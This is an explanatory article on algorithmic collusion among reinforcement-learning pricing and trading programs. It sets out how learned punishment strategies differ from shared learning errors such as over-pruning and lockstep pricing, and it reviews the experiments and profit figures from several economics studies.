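# When Learning Errors Rather Than Strategy Make AI Agents Cause Harm Together

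## What separates a learning error from a strategy?

AI agents that learn from their own experience can harm people together without having planned it. Pricing is the best-studied case. Two sellers each let a learning program set their prices. The programs try out prices and record the profits, and after enough trials both charge well above the competitive level. Customers pay about what they would if the sellers had secretly agreed to fix prices, though the sellers made no agreement and nobody told the programs to cooperate. This is usually called algorithmic collusion. Economists have reproduced it many times in simulated markets, first for goods and more recently for financial assets.

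Such high prices can have two different causes. Each program may have learned that a price cut provokes retaliation, so keeping the price high is more profitable. Or each may have failed to learn that a price cut would raise its profit. The first is a strategy and the second is a learning error that the programs happen to share, but the prices can look the same in both cases.

### A game with two benchmarks

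A small game is enough to show the difference. Two sellers choose, period after period, between a cautious action (a high price) and an aggressive one (a low price). What each earns depends on both choices:

| | The other seller is cautious | The other seller is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious seller earns | 2 | 0 |
| An aggressive seller earns | 3 | 1 |

Within a single period, a seller always earns more by being aggressive: 3 instead of 2 against a cautious seller, and 1 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. If both sellers follow that reasoning, they earn 1 each, and neither can gain by changing only its own action. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the one-period Nash equilibrium serves as the competitive benchmark. The cartel benchmark is the outcome with the highest joint profit. Here, that happens when both sellers are cautious and earn 4 in total, compared with 3 when they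 differ and 2 when both are aggressive. Customers, who are not included in the table, pay for the extra profit.

Researchers place their results between the benchmarks with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index Δ is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. One cautious and one aggressive seller average 1.5, which gives a Δ of 0.5. Any Δ above 0 counts as supra-competitive. Δ measures how much the sellers gain, but not why.

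### How a Q-learner forms its estimates

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions pay by trying them and recording the rewards. Most of the experiments on pricing use a simple form of it, Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation and an action. The entry, or Q-value, is an estimate of the long-run payoff of taking that action in that situation. After every action the program revises one entry:

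new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × new evidence

The new evidence is the profit just earned plus δ times the value of the best entry in the next situation, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When δ is near 1, future profit counts almost as much as current profit, and when δ is 0, only current profit counts. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how quickly recent experience displaces older experience. Suppose a seller with δ = 0 and α = 0.1 has an estimate of 1 for the aggressive action, tries it against a cautious rival and earns 3. The new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2.

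Every other entry stays the same, so the updating is asynchronous. Synchronous updating would revise the estimates of all actions at once. To do that, the program would need to work out what the actions it did not take would have earned, which is impossible for a seller who knows nothing about demand or its rivals.

A program that always took the action with the highest entry (exploitation) would never find out whether its low entries were right, so designers make it explore. In the most common scheme, it picks an action at random with some probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. Exploration loses money, since most random prices are bad, and it makes the market noisier for every other program learning there. For both reasons, designers usually let the probability of exploring shrink towards zero over time. In a widely cited experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic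 Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), this probability starts at 1 and decays exponentially. At the fastest decay considered in the experiment, random exploration reaches each entry only about four times. With α = 0.25, an arbitrary starting value still makes up more than 30 per cent of an estimate after four updates.

A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. That guarantee doesn't hold for two learners in one market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. An entry in one program's Q-table may record what a low price earned against a rival that has since changed its behaviour. Once exploration has faded, the program may never try that price again and so never correct the entry.

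### High prices with a threat behind them

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners could nonetheless learn something that deserves to be called a strategy. Two programs sold similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices. Each program's situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 situations and a table of 3,375 entries. This one-period memory makes a threat possible, because a program can store one estimate for a low price after a rival's cut and a different one for a low price after a calm period. A program without memory has only one situation, so it cannot react to what a rival has just done.

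The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each setting and treated a session as finished once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. At settings in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 periods on average. Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 at every setting. It was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

The researchers tested whether those figures reflected collusion using what is now the standard check, the deviation test. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to whatever price would earn it the most in that period, and then gave back control. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Where both had settled at a price of 1.78, this second cut was about 13 per cent, and the forced deviation lowered the deviator's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on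 average. In most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods, with both programs back at their original prices. Across the sessions, the punishment made the deviation unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

The payoff table shows why a response like this keeps prices high. A seller that turns aggressive by cutting its price earns 3 instead of 2, an immediate gain of 1. If both sellers are then aggressive for two periods before returning to caution, the first seller loses 1 in each period. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about 1.85 today, so the cut is unprofitable. If the other seller did not respond with a cut of its own, the first seller would keep its gain and could repeat it in the next period. There would then have to be another reason why it had not been cutting its price all along.

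Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their programs punished price cuts and did not just drift back to high prices, as any stable system returns to its resting point after a push. When the forced cut was small, both programs next went *below* it before climbing again, which a mechanical drift back would not produce. The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse grid of prices alone would give them. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain Δ dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16.

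The test can mislead if the programs are still learning while it runs. Take a memoryless seller in the payoff table with δ = 0, α = 0.1 and estimates of 2 for caution and 1 for aggression. If its rival turns aggressive for one period, the seller earns 0, its estimate for caution falls to 1.8, and it stays cautious. If the rival stays aggressive for seven periods, the estimate falls below 1 and the seller turns aggressive too. This would look like retaliation to an observer, but the seller has only revised its estimate. Using a brief deviation against programs that have finished learning avoids this confusion.

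Even this model case of a learned strategy contains some error. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, both programs were playing an exact best response to each other in only about half the sessions, though they fell short of the attainable payoff by only about 0.2 per cent. In situations that ordinary play never reached, they very rarely met the strictest standard of rational play. A learned strategy therefore differs from a learning error partly in how much an agent forgoes by not deviating.

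### High prices with nothing behind them

Researchers had doubted some reports of collusion before these experiments. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that firms run by Q-learning programs held back output, which raised prices, and they called this collusion. But the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, conditions under which no threat can work. Calvano and colleagues suggested that the programs may have failed to learn.

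The terms "genuine" and "spurious" collusion come from *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). Collusion is genuine when agents keep outcomes above the competitive level by learning to punish deviators. It is spurious when such outcomes persist because the agents have failed to learn that deviating would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion* demonstrates the difference with two sellers of an identical product that has a unit cost of 1, and customers willing to pay up to 2. Without memory, the only equilibrium is a price one step above cost, about 1.07, and programs that explored at random almost always reached it. Programs that explored only because all their initial estimates were too high (optimistic initialisation) settled at prices far above cost, even with memory when δ, the weight placed on future profits, was close to zero. In the deviation test, patient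 programs with memory and random exploration punished a forced price cut, while the optimistic programs, which were memoryless or impatient, did not.

A mistake of this kind can last when neither seller takes the action that would reveal it. Suppose both sellers in the earlier payoff table have no memory, δ = 0, and estimates of 2 for caution and 1 for aggression, the second left over from a time when both were aggressive. Both choose caution because its estimate is higher, and both earn 2, which confirms that estimate every period. The estimate for aggression is wrong, because aggression earns 3 against a cautious rival, but neither program tries it. A single exploratory try would not be enough to change their choice. With α = 0.1 and a rival that stays cautious, the estimate for aggression passes 2 only on the seventh try, and exploration may have stopped long before then.

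Economists call this resting state an experience-based equilibrium. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2011) introduced the concept as a workable way to study industries in which firms cannot see one another's costs. It has three conditions. First, play stays within a set of situations that recur. Second, in each of these situations, every agent takes the action it values most highly. Third, the value it gives that action matches what the action earns on average in the course of play. The agent can give any value to the actions it does not take, as long as that value is no higher than the chosen action's. The two stuck sellers meet all three conditions, although their behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game.

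Fershtman and Pakes also offer a stricter version, in which agents must value untried actions correctly whenever those actions would lead only to familiar situations. The stuck sellers do not meet this requirement, and an ordinary Q-learner cannot ensure that it does, because it would have to know what its untried actions would lead to.

The self-confirming equilibrium, which the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, is a closely related idea. In it, each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about what the others do, and those beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens in play. The experience-based version uses the values of an agent's own actions instead of beliefs about other players. It therefore describes a Q-learner better, because a Q-learner has no model of its rivals.

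Both concepts allow many outcomes, which limits what they can explain. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, prove that in their model of a financial market, an experience-based equilibrium exists at every degree of restraint from the cartel benchmark up to, but not including, the competitive one, whatever the market conditions. The theory therefore establishes that a shared error can persist once it exists, but only experiments can show whether learning will produce one and how large it will be.

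### In what sense a Q-learner has a strategy

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A trained Q-learner has a strategy in this sense even if it has learned badly. In the two-seller experiment, the strategy is a list of 225 situations with a price for each. Harrington points out in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that a pricing program's strategy is easier to inspect than the one in a manager's head because it is written down in the algorithm.

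Intent is another matter. Q-learners, as Dou and colleagues describe them, do not know whom they are playing against or how their payoffs arise. They keep track of situations, their own actions and their own rewards. This holds for the programs that punish as much as for those that are stuck. A program that answers a price cut with a price cut does so because, in the situation "the rival's last price was low", a low price has the highest entry. It contains no representation of a wrong to avenge or of a rival to deter. (What courts mean by intent and agreement is a separate question.)

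Genuine and spurious collusion differ in the accuracy of the programs' estimates. In both, each program estimates a low payoff from cutting its price. That estimate is roughly correct if the rival would retaliate, but otherwise it is wrong and the program is passing up profit.

### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Researchers disagree about whether high prices caused by a learning error should be called collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep their prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition because it excludes high prices that come from a failure to optimise.

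Dou and colleagues use a less demanding definition, based on behaviour rather than intent. It requires that the agents earn supra-competitive profits and that each could gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. Mutual caution in the payoff table meets both conditions, because each seller earns 2 rather than the competitive 1, and a deviator would take 3 and leave the other seller with 0. The definition does not depend on how the sellers became cautious, so it covers both a pair with a working threat and a pair with a shared misconception. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a learning bias, one of the two mechanisms in their trading simulations, may not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues.

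Other writers differ even more over what counts as collusion. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) calls learning algorithms collusive whenever their prices exceed the one-period Nash level. The columnist Aaron Brown, in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objects that collusion means having a secret agreement. He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper, whose abstract disclaims any "agreement, communication, or intent".

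Some cases are neither clearly learning errors nor clearly strategy. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports on work by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues, who paired a well-behaved learning algorithm with a seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution weighted towards high ones. That seller never reacts to its rival, so it cannot threaten it. Prices still stay high, and neither side can do better by switching to another algorithm on its own, so it is hard to call the result an error. The computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that this is not collusion because "collusion is a two-way thing". The case does show that the absence of punishment does not by itself prove a failure to learn.

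The dispute over terms reflects a practical disagreement. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so these could hardly become a concern for competition authorities. Dou and colleagues answer that in their simulations the learning bias is as robust as the threat, with largely the same consequences for profits and for the quality of prices. The first argument depends on somebody noticing the failure. The owner of a stuck program in the payoff table sees a steady profit of 2, twice what competition would yield, and cannot tell from the sales record that 3 was available. A rival that experimented would soon find out. How long spurious collusion lasts therefore depends less on whether owners watch their profits than on whether any seller keeps trying low prices.

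## How does bad luck make trading programs too cautious?

The two stuck sellers in the payoff table had a wrong estimate left over from a time when both were aggressive. Bad luck can produce the same error in a program that starts with a correct estimate. When payoffs are partly random, even a good action will sometimes do badly several times in a row. A program that then drops the action never collects the later results that would have raised its estimate again. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. In their simulated financial market, it raises the profits of trading programs almost as much as a learned threat does.

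### Why low estimates last

If bad luck makes a program underestimate an action's value, the program stops choosing that action and gets no new results from it, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps choosing the action, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down.

A little bad luck can make a program too cautious, as an example based on the payoff table shows. Suppose the rival stays cautious. Caution then always earns 2, while aggression earns either 8 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The program has δ = 0 and α = 0.5, does not explore, and starts with correct estimates of 2 for caution and 3 for aggression, so it begins by being aggressive.

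If the first draw is bad, the estimate for aggression becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. That is below 2, so the program switches to caution. If the first draw is good, the estimate rises to 5.5. But if the second draw is bad, the estimate drops to 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.75, and the program also switches to caution. Three out of four such programs give up the better action within two tries.

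A longer run of good luck only postpones the switch. After two good draws, the estimate is high enough that one bad draw won't cause the switch, but two in a row always will. Even an estimate of 8, the highest possible, would fall to 3 and then to 0.5. Two bad draws in a row are certain to come eventually, and on average the program stops being aggressive after fewer than three tries.

If the rival turns aggressive, the cautious program earns 0, lowers its estimate for caution, and goes back to aggression. If both programs have made the same error, both stay cautious and keep earning 2 each. If neither had made the error, both would be aggressive and earn 1 on average. Each program therefore loses 1 through its own mistake but gains 2 through the other's.

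An α of 0.5 is unusually high, but it keeps the arithmetic short. With a smaller α, a program needs a longer run of bad luck before it drops a good action.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations knew of this asymmetry long before anyone looked for it in trading programs. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. They showed that learning alone can make people and organisations look averse to risk and change, which is usually attributed to temperament or culture. This happens because any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that are risky or new. Slower learning weakens the bias, but a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

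The effect can occur even when a learner makes no mistake in handling the evidence. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner that averages all the payoffs it has seen. The payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner looks at two of them, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. On average, the ten new payoffs shrink a first average of 1 to about 0.17, while the single new payoff shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across all such learners, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of final estimates are below 0.

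When the payoffs vary five times as much, the bias is five times as large. The effect works against risky actions in particular because a bad start pulls an action's estimate down further when its payoff varies more. Denrell also proves that the bias exists for learners that give each new result a constant weight, as a Q-learner does. For plain averages, the bias fades as the number of samples grows.

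### A market with four kinds of participant

The payoff table has two actions and a rival that never changes. To find out whether over-pruning also occurs in a richer setting where all the programs are learning, Dou and colleagues simulated a financial market. Their study appeared in July 2025 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. It extends a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. The market has four kinds of participant:

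- **Informed speculators** know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. These are the learning programs, and in the main experiments there are two.
- **Noise traders** buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- **Information-insensitive investors** ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. Examples are pension funds that hedge risks and private investors who follow chart patterns.
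- **A market maker** sets the price. It sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It tries to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the asset's value.

Each period brings a new asset that expires when the period ends, much like an option close to its expiry date.

An aggressive speculator places large orders based on its information. Large orders push the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit on each unit. Let *d* be the difference between the asset's value and its long-run average, and λ the amount one unit of orders moves the price. At the competitive benchmark (Δ = 0), each of two speculators trades *d*/(3λ). Together they move the price two thirds of the way to the true value, and each earns *d*²/(9λ) on average. At the cartel benchmark (Δ = 1), each trades a quarter less, *d*/(4λ). The price then moves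 only half of the way, and each earns *d*²/(8λ) on average. Going from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1 therefore raises profit by one eighth.

Luck comes from the noise traders. If they happen to buy when a speculator is buying, they drive up the price it has to pay. The loss equals λ times the noise traders' order times the speculator's own order, so luck affects a speculator's profit more when it trades more.

In the high-noise version of the market, it is hard for a program to learn which order size earns more. There, λ is about 0.002 and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its average and the rival trades at the cartel level. A program that does the same earns 62.5 on average, while its best reply, an order one and a half times as large, earns about 70. But the standard deviation of its profit is 25 with the smaller order and 37.5 with the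 larger one, so the program must detect a difference of about 8 in results that vary by several times as much. In the low-noise version, where the standard deviation of the noise orders is 0.1, the random swings in profit are a thousand times smaller.

The speculators were Q-learners with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.95. They chose among 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, which gives a table of 46,500 entries. Exploration faded slowly enough for random choices alone to reach each entry about 430 times on average. The initial estimates made little difference to the results, so any lasting error had to come from the learning itself.

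Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. They ended each session once neither program had changed its preferred action in any situation for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. No firm could wait that long in a live market, but the researchers point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first.

### High profits at both ends of the noise scale

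The speculators earned more than the competitive profit at every noise level. Δ was about 0.75 in the low-noise market, which meant profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. It fell as noise increased, then rose again to about 0.7 in the high-noise market.

The deviation test gave opposite results in the two markets. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, which raised its profit and cost the other program money. In the low-noise market, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and both did worse as a result, and a weaker punishment followed one period later. In the high-noise market, the program that had deviated went back to its usual orders and the other did not react. The programs in that market had been passing up extra profit that they could have taken in every period without being punished.

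A second experiment removed the previous price from the programs' memory in the low-noise market, so they could no longer punish one another. Δ fell to zero, which shows that the threat of punishment had produced all of the extra profit and that learning errors produced none once the threat was gone. Over-pruning occurs only when results are noisy enough to mislead the programs, so removing the means of punishment is not enough to cause it.

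While the programs in the low-noise market explored, they learned that aggression was profitable, because it does well against a rival that acts at random. When exploration faded, both traded aggressively and earned little, so their estimates of aggression's value sank. In situations where the last price had moved only moderately, these estimates eventually fell below the ones for caution. Both programs then became cautious in those situations, earned more and stayed cautious. After a large price movement, aggression still had the highest estimated value, so the programs traded aggressively, which worked as a punishment for deviating. They reacted to the price alone, so an unusually large order from the noise traders set off the same response as a deviation by the other speculator. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

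When noise is strong, the price depends so much on the noise traders that it reveals little about what the other speculator has done. The programs learn to ignore the price, which makes a price-trigger strategy impossible. Dou and colleagues also prove that even fully rational speculators could not sustain such a strategy in this market when noise is strong.

Over-pruning also appears in markets with few information-insensitive investors, even when there is little noise. There the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price and tries to infer the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators keep their profits only if they hide what they know by keeping their orders small relative to those of the noise traders. When there is less noise, they must trade less too, so the price is still mostly noise. When Dou and colleagues repeated the deviation test in such a market, the other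 program failed to respond at either noise level.

### What strengthens the threat and what strengthens the error

The two mechanisms produce similar profits but respond differently when conditions change:

| Change in the market or the programs | Effect on Δ with a threat (low noise) | Effect on Δ with over-pruning (high noise) |
|---|---|---|
| More speculators (up to nine) | Falls once there are four or more | Falls |
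| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| More patience (δ from 0.05 to 0.95) | Rises | Hardly changes |

More noise weakens the threat because it hides deviations, but it strengthens the over-pruning error because it makes the unlucky results of large orders worse. Adding noise to prices could therefore weaken one mechanism and strengthen the other. Over-pruning, unlike a threat, doesn't depend on patience, because the program has learned to ignore past prices and in effect faces the same one-period choice each time.

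Dou and colleagues capture the error in a formula. A speculator with this bias values a strategy as if it carried a penalty of

(ς/2) × χ² × σ²

where χ is the size of the speculator's orders for each unit of *d*, σ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, and ς measures the strength of the bias. The penalty exists only in the program's estimates. It grows with the square of the order size, so it pushes the program towards small orders, and with the square of the noise. The discount factor does not appear in it. Nobody designed the programs to dislike risk, but they trade as a risk-averse investor would.

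The formula describes the bias but doesn't explain how large it should be, because ς can take any positive value. Its predictions about the direction of each effect match the simulations. The change in the number of speculators is the least informative of the three, because Δ falls in both columns.

### Who pays for the caution

Each speculator earned about 54 per period in both the low-noise and the high-noise market, but the money came from different participants in each. The market maker roughly broke even in both.

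| Noise (standard deviation of random orders) | Two speculators together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |

In the noisiest market, the information-insensitive investors also made money. Where they were scarce, the speculators earned far less, about 0.54 each. Dou and colleagues conclude that these profits came from the noise traders.

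These figures are total gains and losses, most of which would arise even under competition because the speculators know the asset's value and the others do not. If 54 is about 10 per cent above the competitive level, competing speculators would earn about 49 each, and caution accounts for only about 5 of the 54.

In the markets shown in the table, the information-insensitive investors pay for that extra 5, not the noise traders. Even in the noisiest market, where these investors gain 16, they would have gained about 10 more if the speculators had competed. The noise traders lose the same amount whether or not the speculators compete. A random order moves the price against the trader who places it, and the average loss is λ times the square of the noise. With λ at 0.002, the loss is 20 when the noise is 100 and 125 when it is 250, which matches the table.

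The other harm is to the market itself. Prices are useful partly because they reveal what informed traders know. With two competing speculators, the price takes in two thirds of their information, and with a full cartel only half. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. On this measure, a full cartel reduces the informativeness of prices by almost half. They find that higher Δ goes with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism produces it. (Liquidity here means how little a random order disturbs the market maker's holdings.)

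### How much depends on a constant learning rate

A constant α gives a program a short memory. With α = 0.1, half of an estimate comes from the last seven results. With α = 0.01, half comes from the last 69, and with α = 0.001, from the last 700 or nearly so. The shorter the memory, the more easily a run of bad luck can dominate the estimate. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that α would have to shrink to zero for the estimates to become exact, but they argue that real applications often keep it constant.

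In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Dou and colleagues varied α in the high-noise market. Δ was only 0.1 to 0.2 when both speculators had an α of 0.001, but 0.8 to 0.9 when they had an α of 0.1. The speed at which exploration faded had little effect. These results are good evidence that the high profits come from a learning error, since those profits nearly vanish when the programs learn more accurately. They also show that the size of the error depends heavily on α, which the programs' owners choose.

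Replacing the constant α with a plain average of all past results would weaken the bias but not always remove it. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a program that uses this average and explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time. When it chooses between a safe action and a risky one with the same average payoff, the probability that it picks the safe one approaches 1 under fairly general conditions.

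If the risky action is better, the program eventually finds it, provided that exploration fades slowly enough. Even then, the bias towards safety lasted a long time in the simulations. The guarantee requires that the probabilities of exploring add up to infinity over time, so that the program never stops collecting new results. In the trading experiments, exploration fades exponentially, so these probabilities add up to a finite number. The trading programs therefore lack both safeguards in the proof, the growing memory and the continuing exploration. Haupt and Narayanan also found that the preference for safety disappears when the program adds a large enough bonus to the estimates of actions it has rarely tried, which supports the explanation that the bias comes from too few trials of the risky action.

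### Whether a more accurate trader would end it

If owners can reduce the error by lowering α, competition might push them to do so. Dou and colleagues tested this by pairing speculators with different learning rates in the high-noise market. The table shows the Δ that a speculator earned, depending on its own α and its rival's:

| | Rival has α = 0.001 | Rival has α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator with α = 0.001 earns | 0.2 | 1.2 |
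| Speculator with α = 0.1 earns | 0.1 | 0.8 |

These results have the same structure as the payoff table with cautious and aggressive sellers. A speculator earns more with the accurate setting, whichever setting its rival uses. Against an inaccurate rival, it earns more than its share of a cartel's profit. But if both speculators adopt the accurate setting, Δ falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

This seems to support the argument of Calvano and colleagues that firms would soon replace programs that fail to optimise. Dou and colleagues respond with a further experiment in which each program also learned which α to use. The programs tended to settle on high values, so they kept the inaccurate learning that benefited them all. Lower values also make training take longer.

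The experiment covers only programs that choose their own α by trial and error. An owner who tests several settings in a simulator before trading could find that the accurate one earns 1.2 against an inaccurate rival. The rival's profits would then fall almost to the competitive level, giving its owner good reason to upgrade too. Over-pruning is therefore most likely to last where owners use similar software and leave its settings alone. Dou and colleagues consider such similarity realistic because trading firms often build on the same underlying models.

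### Whether it depends on Q-tables

Dou and colleagues describe over-pruning as "a generic feature" of reinforcement learning. The U-shaped relation between noise and profit held at other levels of information-insensitive investment. The main results also held when the grid of possible orders and prices changed, and when the market maker was a Q-learner. The wider research on the hot stove effect also supports the claim, because the effect requires only a learner that samples less of what has done badly. Denrell's averaging learners and the program that Haupt and Narayanan studied do not use Q-learning.

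All of the trading experiments used tables, which make it easy for an error to last. Good results from a medium-sized order do nothing to correct a low estimate for a slightly larger one. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many actions, so results from one order size also change its estimates for similar sizes. This could correct an estimate for an abandoned action, or it could spread one unlucky result to actions the program has never tried. Dou and colleagues leave experiments with such networks to future research.

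Synchronous updating would also avoid the problem, because a program could improve its estimate for an action without choosing it. Dou and colleagues did not use it because it requires a model of the market, and that model may be wrong. Their later work goes beyond simple Q-learners. Goldstein's slides for the European Central Bank describe programs that plan ahead and learn to create price bubbles together.

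## How do pricing programs get stuck at high prices without threats?

Over-pruning requires results noisy enough to mislead a program, but pricing programs can also settle on high prices when chance plays no part in what they earn. This happens even when they can't punish each other because they have no memory of past prices or give no weight to future profit. It happens because the programs change their prices together. Each learns what it earns when both prices are low and when both are high, but it seldom or never learns what it would earn by undercutting alone.

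### Two programs in lockstep

In the payoff table, let the cautious action be the high price and the aggressive action the low price. Two identical programs have no memory, δ = 0 and α = 0.5, and they do not explore at random. Both of their estimates start at 4, which is more than either price can earn, and ties go to the low price. Since the programs start out the same and follow the same rule, they pick the same price in every period:

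| Period | Estimate for the high price | Estimate for the low price | Both charge | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Low | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | High | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | High | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Low | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | High | 2 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.75 | High | 2 |
| 7 | 2.125 | 1.75 | High | 2 |

From period 5 onwards, the estimate for the high price falls towards 2 but stays above 1.75, the estimate for the low price. The programs therefore never charge the low price again, and its estimate does not change. Undercutting would earn 3, but neither program has ever undercut the other, so no estimate reflects this.

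A single random undercut from period 6 onwards would break the pattern. If one program tried the low price while the other charged the high one, its estimate for the low price would rise to 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.375. That is above its estimate for the high price, so it would charge the low price again. Its rival would earn 0, cut its estimate for the high price to about 1, and switch to the low price too. After some more switching, both would charge the low price for good.

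The starting estimates matter too. Optimistic initialisation is meant to replace random exploration. Every price at first earns less than its estimate, so the program keeps switching prices until its estimates fall to what the prices really earn. If both programs' estimates had started at 0 instead, both would have charged the low price in the first period, earned more than estimated, and kept charging it.

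### Updating one estimate or all of them

Programs can get stuck at high prices even if they start out different. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two sellers of the same product, with a unit cost of 2 and customers who bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. The programs chose among 100 prices, with no memory, no random exploration, a discount factor (δ) of 0 and a learning rate (α) of 0.1. Their starting estimates of the profit from each price were random numbers between 10 and 20, although no price could earn more than 8. Competition would have brought the price down to just above 2.

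With asynchronous updating, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. With synchronous updating, which revises the estimates for all prices at once, all 100 runs ended at 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of several thousand.

In most periods, the asynchronous programs earned less than their estimates for the prices they chose. In one run that Asker and colleagues describe in detail, no price earned more than its estimate until period 1,119. After that, a price could lock in once both programs chose it in the same period and half the market at that price earned each of them at least as much as its estimates for all other prices. The programs matched prices 22 times before a match earned them enough to lock in. They then stayed at 8.89, where each earned about 3.4 per period, although undercutting by a single step would have earned about 6.8.

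Synchronous updating also removes the trap in the payoff table. Both programs charge the low price in the first period, and each then lowers its estimate for that price to 2.5. Each also calculates that the high price would have earned 0, and lowers its estimate for the high price to 2. Both then keep charging the low price.

A program needs a lot of information about its market to do this perfectly, but much less still helps. Asker and colleagues gave their programs one fact, that customers never buy more at a higher price. A program that sells nothing at a price of 6 can then lower its estimate for 7 too, because it would have sold nothing at that price either. With this rule, final prices lay between 2.03 and 3.84.

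Programs also got stuck at high prices less often when there were more sellers. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 100 per cent with two sellers to 71.5 per cent with three, 19.9 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten. This fits the way prices lock in, because with more sellers, more programs have to pick the same price at once, and each gets a smaller share of the market when they do.

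Asker and colleagues also gave asynchronous programs a one-period memory and a discount factor δ of 0.95, so that they could punish each other. The median price rose to 10, the monopoly price. But memoryless, impatient programs in the same market reached 8.34, nearly four fifths of the way from the competitive price to 10. Most of the increase above the competitive price therefore doesn't require punishment, at least for programs with optimistic starting estimates.

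### Whether random exploration is enough

Calvano and colleagues attributed this result to the way the programs explored. In their comparison, with 15 prices and 1,000 runs at each setting, memoryless programs with optimistic starting estimates settled far above cost, while those with neutral estimates and random exploration priced competitively. Exploration driven by optimism stops once the estimates have come down, even if the rival later changes its behaviour, whereas random exploration continues for as long as the designer wants. Two programs exploring at random also do so independently, so one will regularly undercut the other by chance.

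Asker and colleagues had also tried random exploration, with much less success. They added it to their optimistic programs for 10,000 periods and then switched it off. At the most intensive setting, the programs were still choosing at random in 40 per cent of periods when the exploration ended, and by then they had tried every price at least 48 times. The median final price was 4.15, about half of what it had been but still twice the cost.

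The two teams agree that random exploration lowers prices but disagree about how much. The number of available prices does not explain the difference, because Calvano and colleagues also found prices close to cost with 100 available prices. The starting estimates are a more likely reason, since lower ones led to lower prices at a given rate of random exploration. The sudden end of exploration in the other experiment may also have contributed, because the programs had formed their estimates against a rival that often acted at random.

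There is a similar disagreement about why Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners held back output in 2008 even without memory or patience. These programs used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(*a*) ÷ T)

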